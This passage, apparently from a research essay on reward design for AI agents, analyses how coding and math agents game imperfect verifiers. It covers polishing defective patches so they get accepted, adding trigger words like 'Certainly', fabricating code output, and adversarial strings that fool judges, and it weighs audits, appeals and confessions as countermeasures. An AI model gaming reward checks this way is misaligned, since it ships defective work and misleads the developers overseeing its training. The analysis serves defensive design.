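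Other tricks could lower the limit much further. Suppose the agent finds one that reduces soundness only from 80% to 78% but gets every defective patch accepted. The trick would earn more reward than careful work at any weight above 0.11, and 22 defective patches in every 100 would reach users, instead of four. A safe weight therefore depends on the best trick the agent will ever find, which developers can't know when they choose the weight.

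Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show how quickly a verifier's error rate can change during training. They trained small language models on arithmetic problems and introduced different errors into an otherwise exact verifier. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the model stopped improving.

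Two similar-looking verifier faults had very different effects. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct working, and its accuracy leveled off below the level reached with an exact verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up its output, which caused the collapse to 0.6% accuracy mentioned earlier. Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier with a lower overall error rate could do more harm than one with a higher rate, so an error rate measured beforehand is a poor guide to a safe weight.

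The arithmetic experiments also tested a form of mixing, in which an exact verifier periodically replaced the faulty one. Gupta and Joshi report that using the exact verifier every 10 steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger word. These schedules correspond roughly to weights of 0.9 and 0.5 on the faulty verdict.

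Dropping the reviewer's verdict from the worker's reward seems the better default. Developers still have one good reason to care about acceptance, which is that a sound patch is no use if the reviewer rejects it because the description is confusing. But they can reward clear descriptions separately, as judged by readers who have no say in whether the patch ships.

*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined car dealership managers' contracts and found that firms seem to base the main bonus on the best available measure and use others to balance it. For a coding agent, useful additions would measure what y misses, such as security and ease of maintenance. The verifier's verdict would be a poor addition because its largest errors favor the behavior the developers want to prevent.

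### Appeals, confessions and higher courts

Developers could instead keep the verdict and build something like a legal system around it. The agent could appeal when a task is impossible or a verdict is wrong, and confess after each task to any tricks it used. A stronger verifier would review appeals, check confessions and audit random cases, while the ordinary reviewer kept a record of past tricks. The idea is attractive because courts also have to decide without a perfect source of truth, and because an agent given an impossible task could appeal instead of cheating.

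Appeals alone wouldn't stop the coding agent from polishing. Even if every rejected sound patch won its appeal and no defective one did, polished work would still earn more than careful work (0.88 versus 0.84). The agent has no reason to appeal when the reviewer accepts a defective patch, so those errors would remain. Appeals do much more to reduce the reviewer's leverage, because the reviewer can no longer punish the agent by rejecting sound patches.

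With these appeals in place, careful work earns more than polished work once the higher verifier reverses more than one in six false acceptances. Random audits of 10% of patches would reverse only one in ten, so polished work would still earn 0.85, against 0.84 for careful work. The audit-corrected reward makes careful work earn more at the same audit rate because it also scales up each error.

Confessions could help find the remaining errors, but only if developers reward confessions separately from patches. The penalty for a confessed trick has to affect how the agent writes patches without affecting how it confesses. Otherwise the agent earns more by not confessing. The higher verifier also has to check the confessions and some of the cases where the agent confesses nothing.

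Training a judge to resist known tricks protects it only partially. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers retrained judges to resist strings of text that had fooled them. False acceptances in later training runs fell from an average of 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.

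A court-like system can therefore remove much of the leverage and make gaming harder, but it still depends on a trusted check of accepted work. If the higher verifier also overrates polished work, the extra stages only repeat the reviewer's mistake. Developers should set up the trusted check before adding the other stages.

### The designs side by side

The table applies each design to the worked example. The second column shows how much more reward the agent gets by polishing than by taking care, and the third shows how much its expected reward changes when only the verdict changes.

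| Reward | Gain from polishing | Effect of the verdict | Delay | Patches needed in each style | Labels or computation | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | +0.06 | 1 | The review | 367 | None | Rewards false acceptances |
| Outcome, from an answer key or exact test | −0.20 | 0 | Almost none | 40 | A key or test for every item | The agent may game the test |
| Random release of 5% of rejected patches | −0.20 | 0 | 30 days | 306 | Trial runs of rejected patches | Rare, very large rewards; unsafe for dangerous patches |
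| Deferred pay for shipped, sound patches | −0.18 | 0.8 for an average careful patch | 30 days | 56 | Monitoring of shipped patches | The reviewer can withhold pay; the data is old |
| Corrected audits of 10% of patches | −0.20 | 0 | The audit | 454 | About 45 audits in each style | The auditor's errors and preferences |
| Counterfactual credit, with y as the final reward | −0.20 | 0 if nothing after submission counts | Replays, plus the wait for y | For five agents sharing a result, 127 releases instead of 242 | Several replays and outcomes per task | Any fault in the measure of y |

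Deferred reward needs only 56 patches because this version gives rejected patches nothing, which also leaves the reviewer with most of its leverage. Adding random release fixes that problem but raises the number of patches needed to 306.

Counterfactual credit only divides a team's result among its members, so developers need one of the other designs to supply that result.

### Mathematics with known answers

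When every problem has a known answer, developers should score each agent's answer against it immediately and ignore the verifier's verdict. They don't need audits or delayed rewards, and counterfactual credit is useful only for agents such as planners, whose output can't be checked against a known answer.

The answer checker still needs attention, mainly because it may reject correct answers. In one audit described by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In another, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The study mentioned earlier, where fixing false rejections raised the final score, used a small language model to recheck only the rejected answers, which made each training step just 6% longer.

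A precise, slightly distorted measure works well for checking mathematical answers. Rejecting a correct answer because of its format slows learning and may teach the model to use a different format, but it rarely rewards bad mathematics. Wrong reference answers are harder to deal with. Adjusting the training algorithm didn't help, and only rechecking the references worked.

A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, but not whether the formal statement expresses the problem people wanted to solve, so someone still has to check that.

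### Code with late defects

Corrected audits suit code best, with 30-day outcomes used to check the auditors. The audits can distinguish careful work from polished work well before the first outcomes arrive. At 100 patches a day and a 10% audit rate, developers audit about 300 patches in a month. If the agent works carefully, about 230 of those will ship, and the developers can compare the audit report for each shipped patch with what later happened.

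This arrangement uses the late outcomes without training the current agent on month-old patches. If the auditors turn out to miss a kind of defect, the developers can change the audit before the agent learns to exploit the gap. The reviewer's verdict can still serve as a control variate in the audit correction.

Developers should also repair weak tests before training on them. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, checking 16 sample programs per task was enough to predict where tests would accept wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false acceptances. In another, an automated process repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. Such repairs leave the auditors more time for defects that tests can't find.

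### Research whose quality may never be settled

None of the decoupled designs can fully score research if nobody will ever learn whether it was good. In that case, an audit or a replay produces only another opinion, and the "yes men" problem becomes serious.

Holmström concludes that if quality is essential but impossible to measure, and competes directly with quantity for an employee's time, the employer should pay no bonus for either. This is an argument against rewarding a research agent for the number of papers it produces or how often reviewers accept them.

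Developers can still reward the parts of research they can check, such as whether the code reproduces the reported figures and whether the proofs are valid. They can also ask the agent to forecast whether each finding will replicate, then try to replicate a random sample and score the forecasts for those findings. The sampling must include findings that look unimportant or certain, so that the agent can't predict which forecasts will count.

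Judgments of importance and originality remain opinions even when they are broken into a detailed checklist. In a medical study described by Gupta and Joshi, when a weak judge scored answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but when other judges compared the answers without the checklist, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the criteria more accurately, but the criteria were a poor guide to quality. Developers can use reviewers' judgments of importance and originality to decide which research to publish or pursue, without using them to train the agent.
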